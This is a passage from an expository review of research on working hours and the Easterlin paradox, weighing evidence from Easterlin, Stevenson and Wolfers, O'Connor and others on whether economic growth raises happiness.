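The young and the old work much less in richer countries. Among people aged 20 to 59, men in richer countries tend to work shorter weeks, but more women have paid jobs. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) reports that in many regions the two exactly offset each other. In the United States, people in this age group, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and still do.

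Gethin and Saez conclude from this that Keynes's expectation was "entirely wrong" and that policy matters more than development. The first conclusion goes too far, because Keynes was writing about the working week of people with jobs, which did become shorter as countries grew richer. The average for all adults doesn't show this decline because women's employment grew.

Gethin and Saez's data are more damaging to Prescott's explanation. Higher taxes on labour go with shorter hours, both between countries and within countries over time. If taxes worked as they do in Anna's case, by reducing the reward for an extra hour and paying for benefits, comparing countries with similar government transfers should account for much of this pattern, but it accounts for only part. When Gethin and Saez also allowed for working-hours rules and the share of workers in formal jobs, which have contracts and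 legal protection, the link with taxes disappeared.

According to the NBER summary, hours are also about 20% shorter in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, than in countries with no such rules, and an economy with only formal jobs would have almost 50% fewer hours than one with none. The second figure is hard to interpret as cause and effect, because formal jobs are scarce in most poor countries and normal in rich ones, yet the average adult works only three hours a week less in high-income countries than in low-income ones.

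Countries with high taxes also tend to have strict rules and more formal jobs, partly because governments can hardly tax or regulate jobs that nobody registers. Few countries have one without the others, so statistical controls cannot reliably separate their effects. Voters who value free time may also elect governments that limit hours. Boppart and Krusell take this view, arguing that over long periods institutions must respond to what people want. To separate the effect of rules from that of preferences, researchers would need cases in which a government changed its rules on hours for reasons unrelated to its citizens' wish for leisure.

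The same problem affects the results for the young and the old. Once Gethin and Saez allow for schooling and pensions, national income no longer predicts how much these age groups work. They infer that government decisions, not higher incomes, reduced the hours of both groups. But countries can afford long schooling and public pensions largely because they have grown richer, so allowing for them excludes one of the main ways growth could give people more free time.

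Regulation is therefore a more likely explanation than taxes for Europe's shorter hours, and lagging pay probably held back the demand for leisure in the United States after 1973. Neither explanation rules out the slow fall in hours that Boppart and Krusell describe as people get richer. Women's employment cannot keep rising forever, so it will eventually stop offsetting the fall in hours per worker. If Boppart and Krusell are right, hours per person should then fall by about 0.4% a year when productivity grows by 2%, even in the United States. On Gethin and Saez's account, however, hours will fall only where governments and unions shorten them.

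## 1974 to 1995: Easterlin's finding that growth did not raise happiness

People took most of the gains from higher productivity as income rather than free time, so the value of growth depends largely on whether the extra income made them happier. Abramovitz called for research on the link between growth and welfare in 1959. Easterlin (1974) responded with *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, written for a volume in Abramovitz's honour. He collected 30 surveys conducted in 19 countries between 1946 and 1970.

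Some of the surveys were Gallup-type polls that asked people whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. The others came from Hadley Cantril, who devised the ladder question and used it in 14 countries around 1960. Cantril's interviewers first asked people about their hopes and fears, so each person defined the best and worst possible lives for themselves.

In all 30 surveys, people in the highest income or status group were happier on average than people in the lowest. In December 1970, 56% of Americans with incomes of $15,000 or more called themselves very happy, compared with 29% of those with less than $3,000. On Cantril's ladder, the top group averaged 6.0 and the bottom group 4.2 across 13 countries. Easterlin thought income mainly caused the difference in happiness. In some of these countries, people largely inherited their class, so their happiness could not have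 determined it.

### Rich and poor countries

The differences between countries were much less clear. These are Cantril's scores, with income per person in 1961 dollars.

| | Income per person | Ladder score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,790 | 6.6 |
| West Germany | $1,860 | 5.3 |
| Israel | $1,027 | 5.3 |
| Poland | $702 | 4.4 |
| Japan | $613 | 5.2 |
| Cuba | $516 | 6.4 |
| Yugoslavia | $489 | 5.0 |
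| Brazil | $375 | 4.6 |
| Panama | $371 | 4.8 |
| Dominican Republic | $313 | 1.6 |
| Philippines | $282 | 4.9 |
| Egypt | $225 | 5.5 |
| India | $140 | 3.7 |
| Nigeria | $134 | 4.8 |

West Germans had 14 times the income of Nigerians but scored only half a point higher. Ten of the 14 countries scored between 4.4 and 5.5, and Easterlin thought any tendency for richer countries to score higher depended heavily on the United States and India. Gallup-type polls from nine countries, mostly conducted in 1965, gave a similar impression. About 12% of the French and 13% of Thais said they were very happy, although France had eight times Thailand's income.

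Fourteen countries are too few to show that there was no link. A logarithmic curve fitted to the table has a slope of about 0.65 ladder points per log unit of income, steeper than the 0.4 to 0.57 that later researchers found among individuals, but the true slope could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.4. Cantril attributed the extreme scores of Cuba and the Dominican Republic to politics, since Cuba had just had a successful revolution and the Dominican Republic was in turmoil. Without those two countries, the slope is 0.5 and statistically significant.

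Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) make the same objection to this early research in general in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*. They argue that some researchers had wrongly treated a lack of evidence for a link as evidence that no link existed. By 1995 Easterlin himself accepted that richer countries were usually happier.

### American happiness since 1946

The United States was the only country for which Easterlin could follow happiness over time. He had ten Gallup polls.

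| Date | Very happy |
|---|---|
| April 1946 | 39% |
| December 1947 | 42% |
| August 1948 | 43% |
| November 1952 | 47% |
| September 1956 (two polls) | 53%, 52% |
| March 1957 | 53% |
| July 1963 | 47% |
| October 1966 | 49% |
| December 1970 | 43% |

Happiness rose until 1957 and then fell back, and Easterlin saw little sign of a lasting trend. Gallup had reported a rise, apparently because it compared only the first poll with the last. A comparison that starts in 1948 instead shows no change, and one that starts in 1957 shows a fall of ten points.

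The wording also changed in the last three polls, where the lowest answer was "not happy" instead of "not very happy". Easterlin therefore relied on the share who were very happy, which the change should not have affected. Polls by another organisation also showed a decline in this share, from 35% in 1957 to 30% in 1965. Easterlin still warned against strong conclusions. He wrote only that if happiness rose with income over time, this was less obvious than the difference in happiness between rich and poor people in the same country.

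Later American data support him more strongly. Stevenson and Wolfers, who reject the paradox overall, found that happiness in the General Social Survey fell very slightly between 1972 and 2006, while real GDP per person rose by 93%. They measured happiness in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. In other comparisons, they had found that happiness rises by about 0.4 of these units per log unit of income. American happiness should therefore have risen by

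0.4 × ln(1.93) ≈ 0.26

Instead it fell by 0.035, with a margin of error from −0.09 to +0.02.

Stevenson and Wolfers suggest that rising inequality could explain much of this. Suppose one household earns $20,000 and another $80,000, and the richer one's income doubles. Average income rises by 80%. If both households' incomes had risen by 80%, each household's happiness would have risen by 0.24. Instead, the richer household's happiness rises by 0.28 and the poorer one's doesn't change, so the average rise is 0.14. After allowing for inequality among the survey's respondents, Stevenson and Wolfers predict a rise in happiness of just 0.07 and call the American record roughly consistent with a link between income and happiness.

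Inequality accounts for less of the gap than this suggests. GDP per person rose by 0.66 log units, but average family income in the survey rose by only 0.32, partly because the two series use different price indices. Accounting for inequality then lowered the 0.32 to 0.17. So about two thirds of the total reduction, from 0.66 to 0.17, came from switching to a slower-growing measure of income. The predicted rise in happiness, 0.07, is still above the margin of error for the actual change.

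The spread of happiness can also change while the average stays flat. Clark, Fleche and Senik found that in Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States, fewer people over time reported very low happiness, and fewer reported very high happiness. In the United States, the spread stopped narrowing towards the end of the series. If growth caused the narrowing, it may have reduced the risk of misery without raising average happiness.

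### Social comparison and adaptation

Easterlin's main explanation was social comparison, meaning that people judge their income against other people's. He compared income to height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches is tall in India, where men average 5 feet 6, but not in the United States, where they average 5 feet 10. If everyone grew by three inches, nobody would feel taller.

A simple formula includes both a person's own income and their standing:

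satisfaction = a + b × ln(own income) + c × ln(own income ÷ average income)

Here *b* is the effect of income itself and *c* is the effect of earning more or less than others. Suppose *b* is 0.1, *c* is 0.3, and Maria earns $40,000, the average income.

| Who gets a 50% raise | Maria's income | Average income | Change in Maria's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Maria | $60,000 | $40,000 | +0.16 |
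| Everyone | $60,000 | $60,000 | +0.04 |
| Everyone except Maria | $40,000 | $60,000 | −0.12 |

A survey that compares rich and poor people in Maria's country would show a slope of 0.4, which is *b* plus *c*. But when growth raises all incomes equally, the slope is only *b*, or 0.1, because nobody's standing changes. In 1974 Easterlin thought that people's standards rose with general consumption, though not necessarily one for one, which allows *b* to be above zero. In *Will Raising the Incomes of All Increase the Happiness of All* (1995), he concluded that standards rise in the same proportion as income, which makes *b* zero.

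Adaptation is the return of satisfaction towards its earlier level as people get used to a change. Someone who moves to a bigger flat enjoys it at first but later takes it for granted. If only comparison mattered, Maria's gain from her own raise would last until other people caught up, whereas adaptation alone would make it fade even if they never did. But complete adaptation could not explain why people born into the upper classes were happier in Easterlin's surveys, since they had always been used to their wealth.

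Comparison with others cannot explain why recessions hurt, because most people's incomes fall together. Easterlin and O'Connor argue that in a recession people instead measure their income against their own earlier peak, when they took on their mortgages and other debts. This is plausible, but the theory then uses one standard when incomes rise and another when they fall, which makes it harder to refute.

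In 1974 Easterlin had some evidence that people's standards rise with their income. In a survey in Taiwan, only 20% of people said their finances had improved over five years in which real income per person grew by about 40%. When Cantril asked people about their hopes, an Indian farm labourer wanted land and a cow, while an American lawyer wanted to join a country club. Easterlin also considered whether pollution and congestion had cancelled the benefits of growth, but thought this less likely because people rarely mentioned them when talking about their happiness.

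None of this shows that other people's incomes make anyone less happy. Large lottery wins raise happiness, but they would do so whether or not people compared themselves with others. Wu (2020), whose work Easterlin and O'Connor cite, tested the effect of comparison more directly with an Australian household survey. If people valued money only for what it buys, spending that others can't see should make them as happy as spending that others can. Wu found that the link between income and happiness came from spending on visible goods, as social comparison predicts. But people choose what they buy, so the result could partly reflect differences between those who like to display their wealth and those who don't.

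### The dispute over Japan

Japan seemed the most striking example of the paradox. Its real income per person rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet Easterlin reported in 1995 that average satisfaction had not improved. At a slope of 0.4 ladder points per unit of natural log income, a fivefold rise should have added about 0.6 points.

The data came from a Japanese government survey, and Stevenson and Wolfers had its old questionnaires translated. Until 1963, the top answer was "generally satisfied". In 1964 the government changed it to "completely satisfied", and the share who chose it fell from 18.3% to 4.4%. In 1970 the question changed from life at home to life in general, and in 1992 the wording changed again. Satisfaction rose in each period between these changes up to 1991, and it rose fastest when the economy grew fastest. It fell during the long slump after 1992.

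Stevenson and Wolfers joined the periods by estimating how satisfaction depended on GDP per person and unemployment, with a separate correction for each version of the question. Satisfaction rose by 0.24 standard deviations per log unit of GDP per person, which implies that a fivefold rise in GDP per person would raise satisfaction by about 0.39 standard deviations.

However, Easterlin's figures did allow for the changes in wording. De Jonge, Kamesaka and Veenhoven explain in *How to Reconstruct a Trend When Survey Questions Have Changed Over Time* that he used averages other researchers had already converted to a common scale. Raters had read English translations of the answers and scored each from 0 to 10. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, even these figures show satisfaction rising slightly with GDP between 1958 and 1987, but the link was not statistically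 significant.

The raters' scores depend on the translation. These are the top two answers from 1964 to 1991.

| | Stevenson and Wolfers | De Jonge and colleagues | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | "Completely satisfied" | "Sufficiently satisfied" | 7.0 |
| Second answer | "Although I can't say I am completely satisfied, I am satisfied" | "Rather satisfied, but not sufficiently" | 6.5 |

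The raters had given the top answer of the earlier period a score of 8.5. If Stevenson and Wolfers translated the later answers correctly, the top answer's score of 7.0 is too low, and the second answer's score of 6.5 may be too low as well. Far more people chose the second answer. Easterlin's averages would then understate satisfaction after 1964 and could hide a real rise.

De Jonge and colleagues point out that Stevenson and Wolfers's corrections also have a weakness. The corrections remove every change in the results between periods, including those caused by changes in society rather than in the survey. The correction for 1970 matters most. It treats a drop of 0.28 standard deviations as an effect of the new question, although the answer options stayed the same that year. Suzuki, a Japanese researcher, thought people would already have taken the old question to be about their lives in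 general. If so, the drop was probably real, and it would cancel most of the estimated gain of 0.39.

In another survey that Stevenson and Wolfers cite, the share of Japanese people who said they were very happy was 16% in 1981, 18% in 1990 and 34% in 1995, so nearly all of the increase came around the end of the boom. Easterlin and O'Connor still listed Japan as a case of flat happiness in 2020, and their reply to Stevenson and Wolfers was mostly about short time series in other countries. Whether satisfaction in Japan was much higher in 1987 than in 1958 depends on how researchers treat the changes in the survey question.

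Easterlin's 1995 paper also covered nine European countries from 1973 to 1989. Real GDP per person rose by 25% to 50%, while satisfaction drifted up in some countries and down in others. At a slope of 0.4, growth of that size would raise satisfaction by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Stevenson and Wolfers consider the series too short to show whether there was a trend. Researchers later revisited the question with longer series.

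### Why richer countries are happier

If people judged their incomes only against others in their own country, people in richer countries should be no happier than those in poorer ones. The evidence available in 1974 seemed roughly to fit this. Better data later showed that people in richer countries were happier, and Easterlin attributed the difference to the countries' histories.

O'Connor sets out this "head-start" hypothesis in a 2026 review. The countries that industrialised first, mainly in north-western Europe, tended to have strong institutions and good schooling, and their people were the first to see happiness as a responsibility of government. These countries later led in social insurance, worker protection and policies to maintain employment. Easterlin attributed their people's greater happiness to these policies rather than to high GDP. Similarly, he attributed longer lives in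 rich countries not to income but to the spread of sanitation and medical knowledge, which also began in the countries that industrialised first.

Easterlin and O'Connor note that Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per person was below $4,000 in 2011 prices, and that Costa Rica began its social policies in the 1940s at about $3,000. They also cite China, where the economy grew very fast in the 1990s but happiness fell as people lost jobs and social protection. Happiness recovered after the government improved both.

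The Chinese case suggests that growth cannot make up for the loss of jobs and security. The German and Costa Rican examples show that countries can start a welfare state while fairly poor, but they don't show that such countries can afford a generous one. Governments pay for pensions, hospitals and sewers out of taxes, and growth increases what they can collect. So growth may have made people happier by funding the welfare state, even if higher incomes alone did little.

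## 2008 to 2026: The dispute over whether happiness rises with long-run growth

In 1974 Easterlin had ladder scores for 14 countries. The Gallup World Poll, which began in 2005, soon provided them for more than 130. In 2008 the economist Angus Deaton published a graph of Gallup's 2006 scores against GDP per person. According to Oparina and colleagues, the slope was 0.84 ladder points per log unit of income, so each doubling of GDP per person was associated with a score almost 0.6 points higher.

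Many economists thought this graph disproved the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin, McVey and colleagues (2011), in *The Happiness-Income Paradox Revisited*, found that puzzling, because the paradox already includes the fact that richer countries are happier. To refute it, critics needed evidence on what happens to happiness as countries grow.

### The claim that three slopes agree

Stevenson and Wolfers offered such evidence in 2008. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010) simplified and updated it in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*. They asked whether an extra log unit of income goes with the same gain in satisfaction between people, between countries and within a country over time. Besides Gallup's data, they used a 2002 Pew Research Center survey of 44 countries, the World Values Survey, which has asked about life satisfaction since 1981, and the Eurobarometer,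 which has covered members of the European Union since 1973. Their slopes, shown below, are in standard deviations of satisfaction, each equal to about 2.4 points on Gallup's ladder.

| | Gallup | Pew | World Values Survey | Eurobarometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the same country | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 | – |
| The same, adjusted for temporary income | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| Countries at one date | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.37 | – |
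| Countries over time, all changes | – | – | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Countries over time, changes over about a decade | – | – | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The adjustment in the second row accounts for temporary ups and downs in income. Based on American studies, Sacks and colleagues assumed that half of the income gap between two people in a given year is lasting, and that a temporary dollar is worth about 10 cents of lasting income. A gap of $1,000 is then worth $550 of lasting income ($500 plus $50), so they divided the slopes in the first row by 0.55.

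Comparing the rows tests how much relative income matters. The slope between people in one country combines the effects of absolute and relative income, while the slope between countries should reflect absolute income alone if people compare themselves only with others in their own country. In Gallup's data, the slope is 0.42 within countries and 0.34 between them, which leaves only 0.08 for the effect of relative income. Sacks and colleagues concluded that relative income plays "at best a minor role".

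This conclusion assumes that richer countries are happier because of their income. If they are happier because of their welfare states, as Easterlin argued, the slope between countries overstates the effect of income and understates that of standing. The slopes over time partly avoid this problem because they compare each country with itself. Both were positive and statistically significant, but one was three times the other.

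### Recoveries and long-run trends

Easterlin's main objection was that these slopes reflected booms and recessions. Stevenson and Wolfers had compared pairs of rounds of the World Values Survey. In three of their six comparisons, the rounds were only five or six years apart, a gap Easterlin and colleagues considered too short to reveal a trend. Two of the other three found a significant link between growth and satisfaction. One of these rested mainly on 11 post-communist countries that were recovering from economic collapse, and the other on two countries, Hungary and South Korea.

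For their own test, Easterlin and colleagues used yearly surveys from 17 Latin American countries between 1994 and 2006. The questions on life satisfaction had changed too often, so they used satisfaction with personal finances, which should respond to growth more directly. Over the whole period, satisfaction did not improve faster in the countries that grew faster. But within each country, output and financial satisfaction rose and fell together around their long-run trends. Both sank after the financial crises of 1997 and 1998 and later recovered. A researcher with data for 2003 to 2006 alone would have concluded that growth made people more satisfied. Easterlin and colleagues also found no long-run link in a second set of 37 rich, poor and post-communist countries, observed for 22 years on average.

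Sacks and colleagues tested Easterlin's criticism about post-communist countries by leaving those countries out. The slope over about a decade fell from 0.47 to 0.35 but remained significant, and they called the criticism "quite simply, wrong". But when they instead removed Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and South Korea, the slope was 0.26 and no longer significant. Easterlin and O'Connor also argued that the series were shorter than they needed to be, because Sacks and colleagues left out a fifth round of the survey that would have added five to seven years.

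Sacks and colleagues' figures give Easterlin some support. Their slopes were between 0.5 and 0.7 for rounds of the World Values Survey about five years apart, but only 0.2 to 0.4 for rounds 10 to 20 years apart. They acknowledged that business cycles, or people getting used to higher incomes, might explain the difference. Bartolini and Sarracino found that the link between growth and happiness weakened as the period lengthened and was no longer significant at 15 years or more.

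Happiness may also fall more when output shrinks than it rises when output grows. Easterlin and O'Connor cite a 2018 study by Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues that found this pattern. If each 1% fall in output lowered satisfaction by 0.02 points and each 1% rise added 0.005, a 4% recession would lower satisfaction by 0.08 points, and output would have to grow 16% to reverse the loss. A country could then grow a good deal over two decades and be no happier if it had a few recessions, and preventing recessions would do more for happiness than speeding up growth.

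### How to estimate a trend, and which countries to include

To find each country's happiness trend, Easterlin and O'Connor fitted a straight line to its scores, which gives the average change per year. For growth, they took the average yearly rise in GDP per person between the first and last survey. They then estimated

change in happiness per year = a + β × growth rate

where β is the extra happiness gained each year by a country that grows one percentage point faster. The paradox predicts that β is close to zero.

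The relationship between growth and satisfaction varies widely between countries. South Korea grew by 5.7% a year between 1982 and 2018, and its satisfaction in the World Values Survey rose by 0.27 points a decade on a scale of 1 to 10. Nigeria grew slightly faster from 1990, yet its satisfaction fell by 0.35 points a decade. Mexico grew by only 0.9% a year, but its satisfaction rose by 0.18 points a decade.

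The result depends heavily on 13 post-communist countries, including Romania, Ukraine and Slovenia. Their economies collapsed around 1990, but their surveys started near the bottom of the slump or later, so the data cover only the recovery. In 10 other post-communist countries, including Russia, Hungary and Poland, surveys began early enough to cover most of the collapse. Easterlin and O'Connor put China in the second group. These are the average trends by group.

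| | Countries | Growth of GDP per person, per year | Change in life satisfaction, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-communist, recovery only | 13 | 5.1% | +0.92 |
| Post-communist, collapse and recovery | 10 | 2.9% | +0.36 |
| Less developed | 21 | 4.2% | +0.24 |
| Developed | 23 | 2.3% | +0.02 |

With all 67 countries, β is 0.005 and significant only by a lenient standard. Without the 13 recovering countries it is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, so it could easily be zero. The 13 raise β because, as a group, they had both high growth and large gains in happiness. Within the group, the countries that grew faster did not gain happiness faster.

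Leaving these countries out is reasonable for the World Values Survey. A country that recovers from a collapse also regains jobs and security, so its recovery may be a poor guide to what happens when a stable country grows by 3% a year instead of 2%. The case is weaker for Easterlin and O'Connor's second test, which uses Gallup's ladder in 123 countries from 2005 to 2019. They excluded all 27 post-communist countries from this test because Gallup's series begin after the collapse. But the collapse had happened some 15 years earlier, and not all growth after 2005 can have been recovery. β is 0.006 and statistically significant across all 123 countries, but 0.002 and not significant when the 27 are excluded.

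The estimate also depends on the length of the series. Easterlin and O'Connor required at least 12 years of Gallup data. When they also included countries with 10 or 11 years, β rose from 0.002 to 0.005, even without the post-communist countries.

### What a hundred years of extra growth would do

Easterlin and O'Connor argued that even their largest estimate was too small to matter. By that estimate, a country that raised its growth rate by one percentage point would need about 100 years to gain one point of happiness. O'Connor repeated the argument in the 2026 review to defend the paradox.

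A century is a long time, but an extra point of growth also adds up over a century. Compared with what it would otherwise have been, income grows by a factor of

1.01^100 ≈ 2.7

The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so one point of happiness goes with one log unit of income, a slope of about 1. That is no smaller than the slopes in comparisons at a single date, which are 0.75 to 0.84 between countries and 0.4 to 0.57 between individuals. If growth raised happiness as much as the differences between rich and poor countries imply, at 0.75 points per log unit, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 130 years to add one point of happiness. The 100-year figure is therefore not evidence for the paradox, and it seems long because one percentage point of growth is a small change.

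But the 100-year figure comes from the post-communist countries in Gallup's data, which Easterlin and O'Connor excluded from their test of the paradox. Their other estimates are lower. Since an extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.01 log units of income a year, multiplying β by 100 gives the slope.

| Data | β | Years to gain one point | Slope per log unit | Gain from doubling income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
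| World Values Survey, 54 countries | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Gallup, 96 countries | 0.002 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| World Values Survey, all 67 countries | 0.005 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Gallup, all 123 countries | 0.006 | 170 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gallup, post-communist countries only | 0.010 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The first two rows, which Easterlin and O'Connor regard as proper tests, support the paradox. The slope makes a large difference for a poor country. Growth from $2,000 to $50,000 per person is a 25-fold increase, or 3.2 log units. At a slope of 0.75, happiness would rise by 2.4 points, roughly the actual gap between low-income and high-income countries. At a slope of 0.1, it would rise by 0.3 points.

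These low estimates are also imprecise. Given the published standard errors, the true slope could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5 in the World Values Survey and from −0.4 to 0.8 in Gallup's data. Both ranges include zero and the slope of 0.4 that Oparina and colleagues found between individuals. The World Values Survey result seems to rule out a slope as steep as the one between countries, but only if the 13 recovering countries are excluded. So the evidence fits a weaker form of the paradox, in which growth raises happiness by less than a comparison of rich and poor countries suggests, but it can't show that growth has no effect.

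### What counts as a meaningful effect

Clark and Senik (2010) wrote in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?* that the real question was whether the correlation is "too small to matter". The answer depends on what one compares it with. In 2022 a charity adviser addressed the question in Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, and O'Connor replied in the online discussion below it.

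Founders Pledge accepted Easterlin and O'Connor's two lowest estimates and calculated from them that doubling income adds 0.07 or 0.17 points (the second figure is higher than in the table because it uses a less rounded β). Studies of cash gifts to poor households suggest that doubling a household's income adds about 0.14 points per member. National growth therefore seemed to do about as much good as giving cash to the poor, which many donors consider an excellent use of funds. One weakness of the comparison is that cash recipients may also become better off relative to people outside the scheme, while growth raises everybody's income.

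Founders Pledge then estimated that in a country the size of Ethiopia, with 115 million people, one extra percentage point of growth for 40 years would be worth about as much as doubling the incomes of 400 million people for a year. So an effect that is tiny for each person in each year can still be large for a country. Founders Pledge did not claim to know how to raise a country's growth by that much.

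O'Connor objected to the conversion. An extra percentage point of growth takes 71 years to double income, longer than many people live, and meanwhile people have more to spend every year. Over that time, the extra income adds up to about 32 years' worth of doubled income. O'Connor divided the final gain of 0.14 points by 32 and got 0.004 points per doubling, which is negligible.

But this calculation adds up the extra income of all 71 years and counts only the happiness of the last one. People are already slightly happier in year 10 and somewhat more so in year 40. If β is 0.002, the yearly gains add up to

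0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 71) ≈ 5.1

points of happiness, each lasting one year. Divided by 32, that is 0.16 points for each year of doubled income, close to Founders Pledge's original figure. After a similar calculation for the first 13.5 years, O'Connor accepted the sum, provided that its unit was one point of satisfaction for one person for one year. O'Connor's other doubt is harder to answer. The surveys span at most 39 years, and nobody knows whether the same relationship would hold for 71.

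Founders Pledge also tested how sensitive the Gallup result was. Easterlin and O'Connor had excluded China as a post-communist country. When Founders Pledge also excluded India, because it too had moved gradually away from socialism, the gain from doubling income rose to 0.3 points. Excluding India had such a large effect because its economy grew by 6.9% a year while its ladder score fell by more than a point a decade. Adding data for 2020 had a similar effect, though the first year of a pandemic is an odd end point for a long-run trend. O'Connor replied, correctly, that 0.3 was within the range already published, but this means that excluding a single country can move the estimate from well below the slope between individuals to about the same level.

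### Rich and poor countries separately

Oparina and colleagues asked whether the answer differs between rich and poor countries. Using Gallup's scores for 2009 to 2019, they estimated the slope first by comparing countries at the same date, then by following each country over time. For the second estimate, they measured each country's income and happiness relative to its own average and to the worldwide average for the year. They then added controls for age, health and employment, and for what they call social variables: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and perceived corruption. These are the slopes in ladder points per log unit. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

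| Country group | Between countries | With controls | Over time | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | **0.75** | **0.35** | **0.62** | **0.57** |
| Low-income | **0.64** | **0.37** | **0.89** | **1.09** |
| Lower-middle-income | 0.35 | 0.00 | **1.88** | **2.34** |
| Upper-middle-income | **0.37** | 0.09 | **0.55** | **0.37** |
| High-income | **1.20** | 0.22 | 1.21 | 0.27 |

Oparina and colleagues conclude from the first row that the paradox fails for the world as a whole. They think it may hold in rich countries, but write that "for low-income countries, economic growth improves the human lot".

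The result for rich countries is much less certain than it sounds. The slope over time is 1.21, steeper than for low-income countries, and it falls short of statistical significance only because the margin of error is wide, from about −0.3 to 2.8. Oparina and colleagues say their estimates for rich countries are consistent with a substantial positive effect as well as a negative one. Adding controls reduces the slope to 0.27, but the controls may also remove part of growth's effect, such as the benefit of better health care.

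Easterlin and O'Connor used the same poll and found almost no relationship between growth and happiness, mainly because they compared one long-run trend per country. Oparina and colleagues also used year-to-year changes, so a boom that makes people happier for two years raises their slope. Their data start in the worldwide recession of 2009 and run through the recovery, though some versions of their analysis control for unemployment to reduce this problem. O'Connor considers such methods insufficient for testing the paradox because the data still vary from year to year. Oparina and colleagues also suspect that recovering post-communist countries raised the slope for the upper-middle-income group, which includes eight of the 13.

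More recent data make the relationship less clear for poor countries. The same method gives a slope over time of 1.3 for 156 countries when applied to Gallup's scores for 2010 to 2024, averaged over three-year periods. Fitting a separate line for each country gives very different results by continent. The median slope is about 2 in Europe and 1 in Asia, but −0.9 across 43 African countries, which means that in at least half of those 43, people rated their lives lower when their country was richer.

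Several differences in method could reconcile this with Oparina and colleagues' positive slope for low-income countries. First, Oparina and colleagues measured each country against the rest of the world. Suppose that an African country's income grows by 10% while its ladder score falls by 0.1 points. Its own slope is about −1. But if scores fall by 0.3 points in countries that did not grow, the growing country does better by 0.2 points, and growth appears to help. Second, a median gives every country the same weight, even those whose slopes are erratic because their income barely changed, while a regression gives more weight to countries with large changes in income. Third, the groups differ, because Oparina and colleagues' low-income group includes Asian countries such as Nepal and Cambodia and excludes richer African ones such as Botswana.

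Some African cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that growth simply makes people happier. In the Gallup data that Easterlin and O'Connor used, Rwanda's output per person grew by 5.5% a year between 2006 and 2019, while its ladder score fell by 0.85 points a decade. Benin's output per person grew by only 1.3% a year, but its ladder score rose by almost 1.5 points a decade. Growth probably helps people in many poor countries, but other things can easily outweigh it over 10 or 15 years.

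### Whether income stops mattering at some level

A popular compromise holds that growth makes poor countries happier until they reach a certain income, after which further growth has no effect. Proto and Rustichini (2013), in *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, found such a pattern after removing fixed differences between countries. Satisfaction clearly rose with GDP per person up to about $15,000 in 2005 prices, then flattened.

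Other evidence does not fit a threshold. Sacks and colleagues found that, with income on a logarithmic scale, happiness rose as steeply with income across rich countries as across poor ones. Oparina and colleagues found the steepest slope between countries in the high-income group. Easterlin and O'Connor reject the threshold for the opposite reason, because they found no significant link between growth and happiness trends in the 71 less developed countries either. O'Connor cites Nigeria, where GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction declined.

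The best-known threshold comes from a 2010 study of Americans by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton. Emotional well-being, measured with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, stopped rising with income above $75,000 a year, but people's ratings of their lives kept rising. A 2021 study by the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, which prompted people on their phones to rate their mood on a continuous scale, found no threshold.

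In 2023, Kahneman, Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers published a reanalysis of Killingsworth's data. Mood stopped improving at high incomes only among the least happy people. Among the rest it continued to rise with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest it rose even faster. They concluded that the yes-or-no questions had not distinguished happy people from very happy ones. All three studies compared people with different incomes, so none tested whether national growth eventually stops mattering.

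### Trust, inequality and the welfare state

O'Connor's review describes several attempts to explain why growth goes with rising happiness in some countries and not in others. Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow used data from 46 countries between 1981 and 2012. They found that growth was more likely to go with rising life satisfaction where income inequality was stable or falling and where people's trust in one another did not fall. Oishi and Kesebir likewise found that growth did not raise happiness when inequality increased.

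Part of the effect of inequality is probably arithmetic, since growth that goes mostly to the rich raises average happiness less. Trust is more complicated, because growth may itself affect it. O'Connor, Sarracino and Slater found in 2025 that growth reduced trust in countries with high inequality.

Bartolini, Sarracino and others have developed this idea into a theory of "defensive growth", in which people buy private substitutes when common goods deteriorate. For example, parents who used to leave their children with neighbours they trusted may now pay for a nursery. They work more to afford it, and both the fee and the extra work raise GDP, although the family may be no better off. In this theory, unhappiness causes some of the growth. The evidence so far links inequality, distrust and pollution to higher consumption, as the theory predicts, but the link could have other causes.

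Easterlin argued that full employment and social safety nets explained why happiness had risen in some countries and not in others. In a study of ten European countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found that changes in happiness over about 35 years followed changes in the generosity of benefits, not changes in GDP. Founders Pledge repeated the 123-country analysis with three alternatives to growth (better health, less pollution and more adequate safety nets) and found that none was more closely linked to happiness than GDP. But its safety-net figures covered only about 30 countries, most of them poor, and O'Connor pointed out that these figures appeared to measure spending, which rises when more people lose their jobs.

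The European result rests on even fewer countries, and generous benefits may be easier to introduce in countries that are doing well in other ways. Still, it meets the test Easterlin and O'Connor set for growth, a link between long-run trends, at least in rich European countries. Nobody has yet shown the same for poor countries, which would have to account for most of any further rise in the world's happiness.

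## Whether happiness surveys miss real improvement

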